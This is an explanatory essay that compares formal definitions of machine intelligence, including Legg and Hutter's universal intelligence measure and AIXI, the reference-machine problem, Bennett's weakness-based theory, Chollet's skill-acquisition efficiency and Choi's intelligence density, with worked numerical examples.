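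A very low score can mean great ability directed at the wrong goal. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) points out that the lowest score goes to "AIXI's twin sister", an agent that plans as well as AIXI but tries to get as little reward as possible. Getting the lowest score is as hard as getting the highest, because both take the same skill at predicting what will earn a reward. With a suitably symmetric reference machine, an agent that acts at random scores exactly halfway between the lowest and highest scores.

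### Where the five test cases fall

Legg and Hutter rank some simple agents by argument, without calculating their scores. An agent that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation beats one that acts at random, because nearly every environment has some regularity it can use. It also beats the chess computer Deep Blue. An agent that also remembers the last two turns does better, for example where the reward comes from alternating between up and down. One that also plans two turns ahead does better still. In their example, a playground slide, resting at the bottom gives a small reward each turn, climbing gives none, and sliding down gives a large one. Over the whole game, alternating between climbing and sliding brings more than five times as much reward as resting, but an agent that looks only one turn ahead will usually rest.

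The table of sums gets a low score because it is useless in almost every environment. The four-state adding machine scores slightly higher because some environments ask for sums beyond 999 + 999. But a finite table that listed AIXI's response to every history up to a sufficient length would score almost as high as AIXI. This is because total reward has a limit, so an agent earns nearly all its reward within some finite time in the environments that carry nearly all the weight. The measure does not exclude such a table, since it sets no limit on memory. Unlike François Chollet, who scores generalisation, Legg and Hutter accept this result. They say they do not care whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table.

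One version of the measure handles the thermostat well. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) allows rewards from −1 to 1, so environments can also punish agents. If swapping rewards and punishments leaves every environment's complexity unchanged on the reference machine, any agent that ignores rewards scores exactly 0. A thermostat responds only to temperature, so it scores 0 however reliably it works.

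Legg and Hutter remark that bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth if success were measured by survival or number of offspring, but they don't score one. To do so, an examiner would have to decide whether to treat the concentration of food as an observation or as the reward. If it is an observation, the bacterium ignores rewards and scores 0, like the thermostat. If it is the reward, a bacterium that changes course when food becomes scarcer is responding to reward and could score higher. The formula doesn't determine which choice is right, so two examiners could score the same bacterium differently.

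Applied to people, the measure avoids some of the faults of IQ tests, since it doesn't require anyone to read or share the examiner's culture. But it may not match what we ordinarily mean by "intelligence". Legg and Hutter suspect that people would score no higher than some learning algorithms, because so much of the human brain is specialised for the human senses.

A system that greatly exceeded people in virtually all domains should score well, and no examiner would have to know the right answers, because the environment's program computes the rewards. But the formula sets no threshold for superintelligence, and any one complex skill adds very little to the score. If the shortest description of chess were 1,000 bits long, perfect play would add at most about 10⁻³⁰¹. Complex environments could still matter together, because there are so many of them.

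### Attempts to use the measure

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly for agents in general, because there are infinitely many environments, the rewards in each may continue for ever, and the weights depend on K, which is uncomputable. Legg and Hutter compare this to randomness. No finite set of tests can prove that an infinite sequence has no pattern, yet mathematicians have a good definition of randomness and use tests to look for violations. The comparison is a fair defence of the definition, but anyone who wants to rank real agents still has to rely on an approximation, which may have its own faults.

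Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, avoided calculating K by choosing programs at random. If a fair coin toss decides each bit, a particular 10-bit program comes up with probability 2⁻¹⁰, so short programs come up more often than long ones. An ordinary average of the agent's results then replaces the weighted sum. An environment's weight comes from every program that produces it, not just the shortest.

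Legg and Veness wrote each environment as a program in BF, a language with only eight instructions, to which they added a ninth that writes a random symbol. On each turn, the program read the agent's recent actions and returned an observation and a reward between −100 and 100. Legg and Veness discarded about a tenth of the programs because they took more than 1,000 steps on a turn. The first bit of each program determined whether to reverse the rewards, so an agent that acted at random scored 0 on average.

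They tested six kinds of agent, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. In trials of 100,000 turns, the scores rose in this order:

1. An agent that acted at random.
2. One that mostly repeated the action with the best average reward.
3. Three increasingly refined versions of Q-learning, a standard method that learns how much reward to expect from each action in each situation.
4. MC-AIXI, a practical approximation to AIXI.

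Legg and Veness expected this order. MC-AIXI lost its lead in shorter trials because it learned slowly. Its score rose with more planning, while a longer memory seemed to stop helping beyond a certain point. The ranking stayed much the same after small changes to the language, such as using 2, 10 or 20 symbols instead of 5.

These results show that the method is practical and can separate better learning programs from worse ones. They are weaker evidence that it measures intelligence, since Legg and Veness checked the ranking only against their own expectations, and nearly all the agents came from one branch of AI. They also had to drop part of the original definition and use trials of fixed length, because they couldn't tell whether a random program would keep its total reward below 1.

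Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, in *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), gave the same test to people and to a Q-learning program. The test simplified a design from Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010). The player moves between connected cells, as do two other characters, Good and Evil. Good leaves positive rewards and Evil leaves negative ones, and each repeats a fixed pattern of moves. The player can see everything except which character is which, and has to identify Good, work out its pattern and follow it.

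Each test had seven environments with three to nine cells, and 350 moves in total. The 20 people, PhD students and staff from a university department, saw coloured squares and symbols chosen to carry no meaning. The researchers had picked the program's settings from 400 combinations by running each 1,000 times. On a scale from −1 to 1, where random play averages 0, the program scored 0.259 and the people scored 0.237. A difference this small could easily arise by chance (P = 0.506), though a group of 20 is too small to rule out a modest gap in either direction.

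The researchers also estimated each environment's complexity by compressing Good and Evil's pattern of moves. People and the program both did worse as complexity rose, as the theory would suggest, but the correlation was weak for people (−0.257) and stronger for the program (−0.444).

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues thought the test wasn't general enough, and didn't conclude that Q-learning was as intelligent as a person. They suggested that the main problem might be the choice of environments. Very simple patterns dominated, and even the complex environments offered no rich interaction and little chance to build on earlier knowledge. They proposed giving more weight to environments that involve social skills and gradual learning. Legg and Veness instead blamed the particular test. Its environments had a simple random structure that suits algorithms better than people, and its designers hadn't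 sampled them from all possible programs.

If Legg and Veness are right, the result is little evidence about Υ. But the original formula also gives the most weight to simple environments, and Legg and Hutter had already suspected that people might not do very well on it. Anyone who is sure that a person is far more intelligent than Q-learning therefore has some reason to doubt the weighting. Testing the definition against an existing judgement is legitimate under Carnap's requirement that a new concept stay close to the old one. Legg and Veness relied on the same kind of judgement when they took their expected ranking as a good sign.

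Legg and Hutter suggested replacing K with a quantity that also counts running time, such as the computer scientist Leonid Levin's Kt, which, unlike K, is computable. Kt is the smallest sum of a program's length and the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps it takes. A 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps gives a sum of 30, while a 25-bit program that runs for 8 steps gives 28.

*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) uses Kt to build a test for language models. The models have to continue sequences such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro", which lists Mediterranean countries clockwise. A language model with 14 billion parameters serves as the reference machine, so common human knowledge shortens the description of a pattern. Across twelve models, performance tended to fall as Kt rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. This is good evidence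 that a measure of complexity can predict difficulty for machines trained on human text. But the test only asks models to continue sequences, a limitation it shares with Hernández-Orallo's earlier C-test. Legg and Veness had objected that such a test leaves out exploration, because the subject's actions don't change what it sees next.

### Should the cost of computing count?

Kt includes the time it takes to run the test, but Υ does not count the time the agent takes to choose its actions. The environment waits for each action, so two agents that take the same actions get the same score even if one is slower.

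Legg and Hutter reply that including resource limits in the definition would be either superfluous or wrong. If every real agent has limited resources, the definition doesn't need to mention the limits. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computing, it would be strange to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They regard efficiency, or intelligence per unit of computation, as a separate and important quantity.

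The rat is a good argument against dividing the score by brain size, but a weaker one against a time limit, because a rat that took a year over each decision would achieve very little in a world that kept changing. A time limit would also add something to this measure, which scores an agent's choices without counting how long they take, so an agent could score perfectly with choices that would come far too late in practice. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) lists perfect memory and giant computing resources among the unrealistic assumptions behind AIXI. It describes an alternative by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring called space-time-embedded intelligence, which treats the agent as part of the world it acts in. A simpler remedy is to report an agent's score together with the time and memory it was allowed. This keeps Legg and Hutter's distinction between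 ability and efficiency, and it prevents a giant table from being mistaken for a practical machine.

### Can reward stand for every goal?

Chen's objection that people and machines want different things applies less directly to this measure, because every agent faces the same rewards. But the score measures how well an agent pursues the goals it is given, and an agent may have other goals. A brilliant person who didn't care about green arrows could do badly on the test with Good and Evil. Legg and Hutter note that with animals it is also hard to separate learning what the task is from learning how to do it. An examiner can offer food or money, but a low score could still mean that the subject wasn't trying.

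Legg and Hutter also discuss the objection that the universe doesn't give agents rewards. When someone touches a hot stove, the pain comes from the person's own body. Perhaps the agent should then produce its own rewards, but an agent with full control of them could give itself the maximum forever, which they compare to taking drugs. They think a more accurate model would have a third part, a goal system that observes the environment and issues rewards. They include this system in the environment to keep the formula simple.

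This simplification is reasonable when an examiner designs the test, because the examiner decides what earns points. It is harder to apply to an organism in nature, where nobody has specified the rewards. A biologist could treat food, survival or offspring as the reward, and each choice could give the same behaviour a different score.

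## Checking whether the score depends on the machine chosen

Even when everyone agrees on the rewards, an agent's universal intelligence still depends on the reference machine, which determines how much weight each environment gets. The invariance theorem limits how much program lengths can differ between machines. This makes the choice of machine fairly harmless for a system that only predicts, but not for one that acts.

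### What the invariance theorem guarantees

Suppose the shortest program for a string has 500 bits on machine V, and a 200-bit program makes machine U imitate V. U can then print the string from the 200-bit program followed by V's 500-bit one, so the string's complexity on U is at most 700 bits. The same 200-bit program works for every string. Some other program makes V imitate U. If c is the length of the longer imitation program, then for every string x

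|Kᵤ(x) − Kᵥ(x)| ≤ c

In *How to Build Conscious Machines*, Bennett (2025) compares reference machines to programming languages. If a language has a built-in command for the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, one short line prints the first 100 numbers. In a language without that command, the programmer has to write out the procedure. This adds a fixed length, c, to the program, because printing the first million numbers takes the same procedure. But c has no upper limit across all machines, since someone can always design a machine with a stranger set of built-in commands.

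A fixed increase in program length does little harm to prediction. A predictor can guess each bit of a sequence before it appears by weighing the programs that might produce the sequence. Like AIXI, it gives shorter programs more weight, doubling the weight for each bit saved, and it guesses the bit with more total weight behind it. When it guesses wrong, the programs behind that guess drop out, taking at least half of the remaining weight with them. The program that really produces the sequence never drops out, so if it is 20 bits long, the total weight can halve at most 20 times. The predictor therefore makes at most 20 mistakes, however long the sequence is. On a machine where the program takes 220 bits, the limit rises to 220 mistakes, so the predictor may take longer to learn.

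The predictor always finds out whether its guess was right, because the guess has no effect on the next bit, but an agent sees only the consequences of what it did. For example, someone who believes that every restaurant in town but one serves poisonous food will always eat at that one, and so will never find out whether the belief is wrong. In *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010), Laurent Orseau identifies this change from passive prediction to action as the reason it is difficult to prove AIXI optimal, and shows that AIXI is sometimes suboptimal.

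### Reversing the order of two agents

The specialist won the earlier three-environment example because environment A, the only one where it earned any reward, had the shortest program. Another reference machine could swap the program lengths of A and C.

| Environment | Old length | New length | New weight | Specialist earns | Generalist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 5 bits | 0.03125 | 1 | 0.6 |
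| B | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 5 bits | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Score Υ | | | | about 0.031 | about 0.244 |

The agents and environments are the same as before, but the specialist's score falls from 0.25 to about 0.031. The generalist does equally well everywhere, so its score stays at 0.244, which is now almost eight times the specialist's.

No length changed by more than 3 bits, so the theorem holds here with a small constant. But each extra bit halves a weight, so a difference of c bits in length can change the weight by a factor of 2ᶜ. For c = 200 the factor is about 10⁶⁰, which is too large to constrain scores that lie between 0 and 1. Changing the machine can therefore reverse the order of two scores, whereas switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the numbers but never which of two rooms is warmer.

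### A belief that no experience can correct

Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI can get stuck like the person with one restaurant. Their construction has four steps:

1. Choose any policy that a program can carry out, such as always doing nothing.
2. Take the usual weighted mixture of all computable environments.
3. Construct a trap, an environment that behaves exactly like the mixture while the agent follows the chosen policy. After the first deviation it pays no reward ever again, a condition that Leike and Hutter call hell.
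4. Choose a small number ε. Give the trap a weight of ½ and the original mixture a weight of ε/2.

Every computable environment still has some weight, so the new weights are as universal as the old ones, and some reference machine produces them. If ε is 0.01, AIXI initially assigns about 99% probability to being in the trap. While it follows the policy, the trap and the mixture predict the same observations, so this probability never changes. If it deviates, its expected reward is at most about 0.0099, because it has about a 1% chance of being outside the trap and the highest possible reward is 1. If the expected reward for following the policy is 0.3, AIXI will follow it. It might deviate only if that expected reward fell to about 0.01.

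Leike and Hutter apply this to a task in which the agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly. If the chosen policy gets only every third bit right, AIXI will do the same, which is worse than guessing at random. This can't happen if AIXI maximizes only the next reward, because threats about later rewards then don't affect its choices. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives a later version of the proof that builds a separate trap for each environment, so the problem doesn't depend on treating the whole mixture as one environment.

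The theorem implies that someone can take a policy that scores close to the minimum and choose a reference machine that makes AIXI follow it, so a perfect planner can be among the least intelligent agents on the original scale. We can also keep AIXI fixed and change the reference machine used to measure intelligence. Consider an environment that gives zero reward forever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and the maximum reward forever otherwise. If the new machine gives this environment a weight of 0.999, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. For any computable policy, including doing nothing, some machine puts its score as close to the maximum as we like.

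If the agent has a fixed lifetime, there is even a machine on which every policy gets the same score. Every program on this machine begins with a string of bits that scrambles the agent's actions. Averaged over all such strings, the agent's choices make no difference to its expected score.

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This property involves no weights, so it doesn't depend on the reference machine. But Leike and Hutter show that every agent has it. Suppose agent B does better than agent A in some environment. The two must act differently at some point in it. We can construct another environment that is identical up to that point, then gives the maximum reward forever if the agent takes A's action and no reward if it takes any other. A does better than B there, so B doesn't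 do at least as well as A in every environment.

Changing the machine can therefore reverse any ranking of two agents, unless they earn the same reward in every environment. Each agent does better than the other in some environment, and some machine gives that environment nearly all the weight. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, though they allow that it may still serve as a gold standard for AI. Under the measure itself, a comparison of two agents' intelligence is incomplete unless we specify the machine.

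### Looking for a natural machine

An obvious reply is that nobody would choose a machine designed around a trap. Leike and Hutter agree that such machines are unnatural, and hope their examples will help in the search for natural ones. But the reply works only if there is a rule that excludes the bad machines without simply listing them.

In 2010 Markus Müller tried to derive a weighting of universal machines from how easily they imitate one another, so that nobody would have to choose the weights. He imagined moving from machine to machine at random, with a higher chance of moving to one that takes a shorter program to imitate. Each machine's weight would be the proportion of time spent on it, if those proportions settled down. Leike and Hutter report that no such stable distribution exists.

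Another proposal is to accept only machines that can imitate a standard machine, and be imitated by it, with short programs. This moves the arbitrary choice to the standard machine, and it may not exclude the trap machine. With ε at 0.01, the trap machine needs only 7 extra bits to imitate the original. The number of extra bits the original needs to imitate the trap machine depends partly on the length of the chosen policy's description, and "do nothing" has a very short description.

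We could instead test agents on several ordinary machines and report only the rankings that are the same on all of them. Legg and Veness's ranking held when they made small changes to their programming language. That is encouraging, but the versions of the language were very similar, and a shift of only 3 bits was enough to reverse the ranking in the example. Consistent results on a few machines would support the ranking for those machines but wouldn't show that it holds on others.

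Leike and Hutter also discuss making the agent explore more. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp does this, and on average its performance approaches the best still available to it, whichever reference machine is used. To do so, it must take actions that it knows are likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can even meet the standard by walking into a trap, where no action is much better than any other. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *aixi can be arbitrarily bad* objects that an agent with good initial beliefs will explore sensibly anyway, and that a limited period of forced exploration may not remove every dangerous false belief. Whether or not exploration helps the agent, it doesn't change the measure, so an examiner who uses a bad reference machine will still get a bad ranking.

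The problem goes away in at least one class of environments. If an agent can always return to any situation it has left, and always gives weight to the distant future, its early mistakes don't matter in the long run. Leike and Hutter note that a Bayesian agent for such environments eventually performs as well as possible. But organisms can make fatal mistakes, so a measure restricted to these environments would leave out much of what makes good judgement valuable.

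### Bennett's objection to software minds

In *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, Bennett (2022) thinks that the score's dependence on the machine reveals a wider mistake in how people think about AI. He writes performance as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the software, f₂ the machine that interprets it and f₃ the world in which it succeeds or fails. Changing the machine can change the result, so he regards any claim about the performance of the software alone as subjective.

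Bennett (2024), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, calls the mistake computational dualism, after Descartes, who held that mind and body were different substances that interacted through the pineal gland. Software takes the place of the mind, hardware the body, and a Turing machine the gland. Bennett argues that software is only a state of hardware, so theories about superintelligent software describe something that can't act on its own. Bennett (2025), in *What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, extends the objection to Chollet's measure, which also uses Kolmogorov complexity. He adds that the person who decides whether an AI has done its job is also part of f₃.

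Leike and Hutter's theorems support conclusions about hardware less than they seem to. Their reference machine determines the length of each hypothesis, and therefore AIXI's initial beliefs, but it doesn't run AIXI. With those beliefs fixed, AIXI would choose the same actions on any hardware that could run it. Bennett admits that his functions involve "significant abuse of notation". Legg and Hutter also score a policy, which describes what a system does, so their score already includes any effect of the hardware on the system's behaviour.

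Bennett is right that a program's abilities depend on what surrounds it. A driving program written for a small car may do badly in a lorry, and even the software that runs an evaluation can change an AI system's score. But if a claim specifies the car or the hardware, anyone can check it, so it is relative but not subjective.

Bennett also argues that Pareto optimality is trivial only if someone can change part of the combination of environment, machine and algorithm. But the proof that every agent is Pareto optimal never changes the machine. It compares agents across all computable environments, as a measure of general ability has to. If we fix a single environment, we can easily define the most successful agent in it, but we're then measuring skill at one task.

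### Weakness in a world of four states

Bennett's alternative treats the agent as part of its environment and the laws of nature as the interpreter of both, which he writes as f₂(f₃(f₁)). He calls this pancomputational enactivism. Enactivism is the view that cognition consists in what an organism does in its surroundings. A machine that sorts vegetables and fruit can illustrate his abstract definitions.

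Suppose the world has four possible states, one for each object that could be in front of the machine: a tomato (red and round), a chilli (red and long), a lime (green and round) or a cucumber (green and long).

A declarative program is any set of states. It has no instructions. It is true in the states it contains and false in all others. For example, "red" is the set containing the tomato state and the chilli state. With four states, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible programs.

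An abstraction layer is the part of the world that a particular body can register. Its vocabulary is a selection of programs. The sorting machine's has four: red, green, round and long. A statement is a set of programs from the vocabulary that can all be true together, so "red, round" is a statement but "red, green" isn't. This vocabulary allows nine statements, including the empty one. A completion of a statement is a statement that contains all the same programs and possibly more. "Red" has three completions: "red" itself, "red, round" and "red, long".

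A task consists of some inputs and a set of correct outputs, chosen from the completions of the inputs. The machine has handled a tomato, which belongs in the box, and a cucumber, which doesn't. The inputs are therefore "red, round" and "green, long", and only "red, round" is a correct output.

A policy is a statement that restricts the outputs. It is correct if it allows exactly the correct ones. Three correct policies are "red", "round" and "red, round". They all accept the tomato and reject the cucumber, but they give different results for new objects. "Red" accepts a chilli, "round" accepts a lime, and "red, round" accepts neither.

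The weakness of a policy is the number of its completions. "Red" and "round" have three each, while "red, round" has one. Bennett's rule is to choose the weakest correct policy, because "explanations should be no more specific than necessary". The machine should therefore reject "red, round" and can choose either of the others.

The utility of intelligence is the weakness of the weakest correct policy minus the number of correct outputs, here 3 − 1 = 2. If the machine had only two programs, one true of tomatoes and the other of cucumbers, it would have one correct policy with one completion, and the utility would be 1 − 1 = 0. A body that can't register colour and shape separately can't form a broader rule, so it wouldn't benefit from greater intelligence.

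Bennett gets the upper bound by choosing both the body and the policy. For a given task, this means taking the vocabulary with the highest utility, then the weakest correct policy in it. Utility is highest when the vocabulary contains every program. With all 16, "red" has 248 completions and there are 64 correct outputs, so the utility is 184. Bennett accepts that no real system can reach the bound in general, because bodies have finite vocabularies and a very large vocabulary could make tasks intractable.

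### Whether the arbitrary choice comes back

The upper bound doesn't depend on a choice of vocabulary, but any real system has a vocabulary. In the sorting example, adding a single program determines which policy wins.

| Vocabulary | Completions of "red" | Completions of "round" | Weakest correct policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, green, round, long | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| The same four and "chilli" | 5 | 3 | Red |
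| The same four and "lime" | 3 | 5 | Round |
| All 16 programs | 248 | 248 | Tie |

After seeing the same tomato and the same cucumber, a machine with a program for chillies will put chillies in the box, while one with a program for limes will put in limes. This is much like changing the reference machine in the earlier example.

Bennett can reply that an examiner chooses the reference machine, whereas the vocabulary is a physical fact about the system. This is an advantage when we study one system. But to compare a bacterium with a computer, someone has to decide which programs each of them registers, and whether a chemical change in the bacterium counts as a program. The definitions don't settle that, since any set of programs can form a vocabulary.

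Using all the programs avoids this difficulty but creates another. The tie in the last row depends on dividing the world into four states. If we count large and small red chillies as separate states, "red" covers three states while "round" covers two, and "red" becomes the weaker policy. Bennett would say that nature determines the states, but also says that nobody can know what they are, so no examiner could calculate the objective answer.

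The assumption about tasks matters even more. Bennett assumes that all tasks are equally likely, because any other assumption would mean that the environment favours some goals over others. Suppose the machine is now given a chilli. If its earlier answers remain correct, there are two possible tasks. "Red" is correct if the chilli belongs in the box, and "red, round" is correct if it doesn't. If the two tasks are equally likely, the weaker policy has no advantage.

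The same is true in general. A policy allows exactly one set of outputs for any given set of inputs, so each policy that fits the past fits exactly one larger task for each way of adding inputs. If we count every combination of inputs and correct outputs as a separate task, all these policies generalise to the same number of tasks.

The proof in Bennett's thesis reaches a different result because it counts tasks with the same correct outputs as one. In the sorting example, "red" then fits three different sets of outputs and "red, round" fits only one. Bennett groups these tasks because they have the same goal in different circumstances. The advantage of weakness in this example depends on that grouping, which may be a sensible way to count goals but isn't the only impartial one.

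An earlier version of the proof miscounted the tasks, which Bennett calls a significant error. He credits Nora Belrose with noticing it, and he added several steps to correct it. He also addresses the worry that the framework can't sort things into more than two classes. His solution is to add a program that tells the classes apart, an idea he credits to a comment Gabriel Simmons published in 2024.

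There is a further problem with an example in the thesis, where Bennett uses eleven programs to try to show that the weakest correct policy can be longer than the shortest one. He compares a two-program policy with a stronger one-program policy. But he overlooks another correct one-program policy that is weaker than both, so the example doesn't show a conflict between weakness and brevity.

Bennett also tested his rule on binary addition and multiplication. Choosing the weakest policy generalised at 1.1 to 5 times the rate of choosing the shortest, and the advantage was greatest when there were few examples. This is some evidence that weakness is useful, at least for arithmetic. It is less strong as evidence against Kolmogorov complexity, because "shortest" here refers to descriptions within Bennett's own framework. He says this was the closest analogue to compression he could use without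 making performance subjective again. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, weakness is computable when the vocabulary is finite, but he acknowledges that his method needs a lot of computation.

Bennett's explanation of why simple rules so often work in practice is that a body can hold only a limited number of programs, so natural selection favours bodies in which short statements express weak constraints. Human languages, he argues, inherit this bias because they come from such bodies. If he is right, an ordinary programming language may be a better reference machine than one chosen at random, since its short programs tend to describe patterns that matter to people. It would still be a questionable standard for a bacterium, or for a machine in surroundings quite unlike ours.

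Bennett concludes from his upper bound that artificial general intelligence will be "safer, but more limited" than earlier theories suggested, but the bound doesn't support a conclusion about safety. It shows that finite bodies restrict what any system can learn, and human bodies are finite too. A machine could remain far below the bound and still be far more capable than people, and the theory doesn't establish how far human ability is from the bound.

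## Scoring generalisation instead of performance

Generalisation means performing correctly on cases that a system has neither stored nor met while learning. Bennett's sorting machine had handled one tomato and one cucumber, and its policy mattered because it determined how the machine would sort a chilli or a lime. Legg and Hutter's score doesn't require generalisation, since a large enough table of stored responses can score almost as high as AIXI. Other researchers have tried to include generalisation in the definition of intelligence, so that stored responses can't substitute for it.

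### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block described the most famous table of this kind in 1981 to argue against the view that a machine's behaviour settles whether it is intelligent. Turing had proposed a behavioural test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. If the test has a time limit, the judge can type only a finite number of different messages, so the number of possible conversations is also finite. In principle, a team of people could write a sensible reply for every point in every conversation. A machine with this list could pass by looking up the conversation so far and printing the stored reply, but the team would have done all the thinking behind the replies.

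Unlike the table of sums, Block's table has an entry for everything a tester could type. The tester can't tell from its answers that it is only a table, so a definition of intelligence has to take something other than answers into account.

One candidate is the size of the table. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, considers conversations of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10⁴⁰⁰ of them, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a table that lists them all would exceed any realistic limit on memory. But small tables are easy to build, and a memory limit doesn't exclude them. A student who memorises the answers to past exam papers has one, and so does an AI system whose training data included a benchmark's questions.

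### Chollet: skill relative to what it cost

The AI researcher François Chollet (2019) defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking into account prior knowledge, experience and the difficulty of generalising. ARC Prize, which runs tests based on his work, points out that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can produce it by building the answers into a system or training it on unlimited data.

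In simplified form, one task contributes

generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

to the score, and the full formula averages over tasks and ways of training. All three quantities are fractions of the information in the shortest program that solves the task. Suppose that program has 1,000 bits, and the shortest program that fits the practice examples supplies 400 of them. The generalisation difficulty is then 0.6. One learner starts with 100 relevant bits and gets 400 from practice, so it scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.4) = 1.2. Another reaches the same skill but starts with 400 bits and gets 600 from practice, so it scores 0.6/(0.4 + 0.6) = 0.6.

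If the practice examples include every question in the test, the shortest program that fits them already solves the whole test, so the difficulty and the score are both 0. In Block's table, all the skill counts as prior knowledge because the team put it there.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because they depend on Kolmogorov complexity. Chollet therefore created a practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the subject must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second.

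The test is deliberately limited to human-like tasks. A comparison of learning efficiency is fair only if the subjects start with similar knowledge, and nobody can list the prior knowledge relevant to every possible task. But we know some of what people start with. *On “On the Measure of Intelligence” by F. Chollet (2019)* (2020), a commentary on the proposal, mentions elementary geometry, arithmetic, physics and the idea of an agent. ARC's designer could therefore state what prior knowledge the puzzles assume.

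This makes the measure usable but narrows the range of systems it can compare. A bacterium can't attempt ARC, for example. We could choose a separate set of tasks for bacteria, but "more intelligent" would then mean more efficient at one set of tasks for bacteria and at another for people.

Efficient learning is also probably not all we mean by intelligence. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts it as a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole everyday notion reduces to it. An experienced engineer who now learns slowly can still solve problems that a quick beginner can't. Chollet's measure covers learning quickly but leaves out much of what the engineer can do.

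### Wang: adapting without enough knowledge or time

Pei Wang, who applied Carnap's criteria to intelligence, defines it as the capacity of a system to adapt to its environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. The system has limited processing power, and new tasks can arrive at any moment, have deadlines, and may not resemble earlier ones. For example, a doctor in an emergency ward has to treat a patient before the test results arrive, and change the treatment if they surprise her.

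Block's table fails both parts of the definition, because it never adapts and it has an answer stored for every question. A pocket calculator also fails, since it has everything it needs for its sums built in and does the thousandth the same way as the first. AIXI fails because it has unlimited time to consider every program. This follows from Wang's view that intelligence is a way of coping with limits, though it is awkward for anyone who wants AIXI at the top of the scale.

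Wang's definition provides no way to score the difference between a system that adapts well under pressure and one that adapts badly. "Insufficient" also depends on the task, because the same computer may have ample memory for draughts and far too little for planning a city's traffic.

### Choi: outputs per bit

Choi proposes a measure that needs no rewards, no training history and no list of human priors. The intelligence density of a system S is

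I(S) = log N(S) / C(S)

C(S) is the length in bits of the program and data needed to specify the system. N(S) is the number of independent outputs it can produce in response to different inputs. Two outputs o and o′ are independent if knowing one doesn't allow a shorter description of the other. This means K(o | o′) ≈ K(o) and K(o′ | o) ≈ K(o′), where K(o | o′) is the length of the shortest program that produces o when given o′, and K(o) is the length without it. A rock scores near 0 under this condition because its temperature at one moment largely determines its temperature at the next.

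An XOR gate, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, has two possible outputs. Choi estimates its description length at about 4 bits, so its density is (log₂ 2)/4 = 0.25.

A multiplication table for the digits 0 to 9 has 100 entries. Each entry takes about 7 bits, so the table takes about 700 bits and its density is log₂(100)/700, or about 0.01. Long multiplication uses the same table plus roughly 100 bits of rules for carrying and adding, for a total of about 800 bits. There are 10²ⁿ pairs of n-digit numbers, so its density is log₂(10²ⁿ)/800, or about 6.6n/800.

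| System | C in bits | log₂ N | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR gate | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Table of one-digit products | 700 | 6.6 | 0.01 |
| Table of 100 × 100 products | 70,000 | 13.3 | 0.0002 |
| Long multiplication, 10 digits | 800 | 66 | 0.08 |
| Long multiplication, 100 digits | 800 | 664 | 0.83 |
| Long multiplication, 1,000 digits | 800 | 6,644 | 8.3 |

As the numbers get longer, a table's density falls towards 0, while the density of long multiplication rises without limit. Choi bases his main criterion on this difference: a system knows a domain if N grows without bound as the domain grows while C stays fixed. Block's table has a density of about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ for 100-word conversations, and its density is even lower for longer ones.

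An earlier version of the paper leaves out zero, so its table has 81 entries and the density of long multiplication is 6.6n/667. That density reaches 1 at about 100 digits, rather than the later version's 120 or so. For the table of 100 × 100 products, the later version gives 0.00005, but the value calculated from its own figures is about 0.0002. Neither discrepancy affects the direction of growth.

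The criterion also separates systems that would score the same on a behavioural test. A circuit that adds n-bit numbers needs about twice as many gates when n doubles, so C grows in proportion to log N and the density stays constant. The four-state adding machine uses the same rules for numbers of any size. Choi concludes that such a circuit only computes sums, while an algorithm like the adding machine's knows addition, even if both give the same answer for every sum that fits the circuit.

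The choice of reference machine is a smaller problem for this measure than for universal intelligence. If another machine made the multiplication program 200 bits longer, the density would be 6.6n/1,000, which still grows without limit. Scores at a fixed n depend more on the choice. At 35 digits, the original program scores 0.29, above the XOR gate, while the longer one scores 0.23, below it.

### Counting the outputs

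N is supposed to count outputs, but Choi counts inputs in the multiplication examples. The table's 100 products include only 37 different numbers, since many repeat. For example, 12 appears as 2 × 6, 3 × 4, 4 × 3 and 6 × 2. The table's density is therefore (log₂ 37)/700, or about 0.007. With the same correction, the density of long multiplication still grows without limit, because multiplying by 1 already gives every number of up to n digits, which makes log₂ N at least 3.3n.

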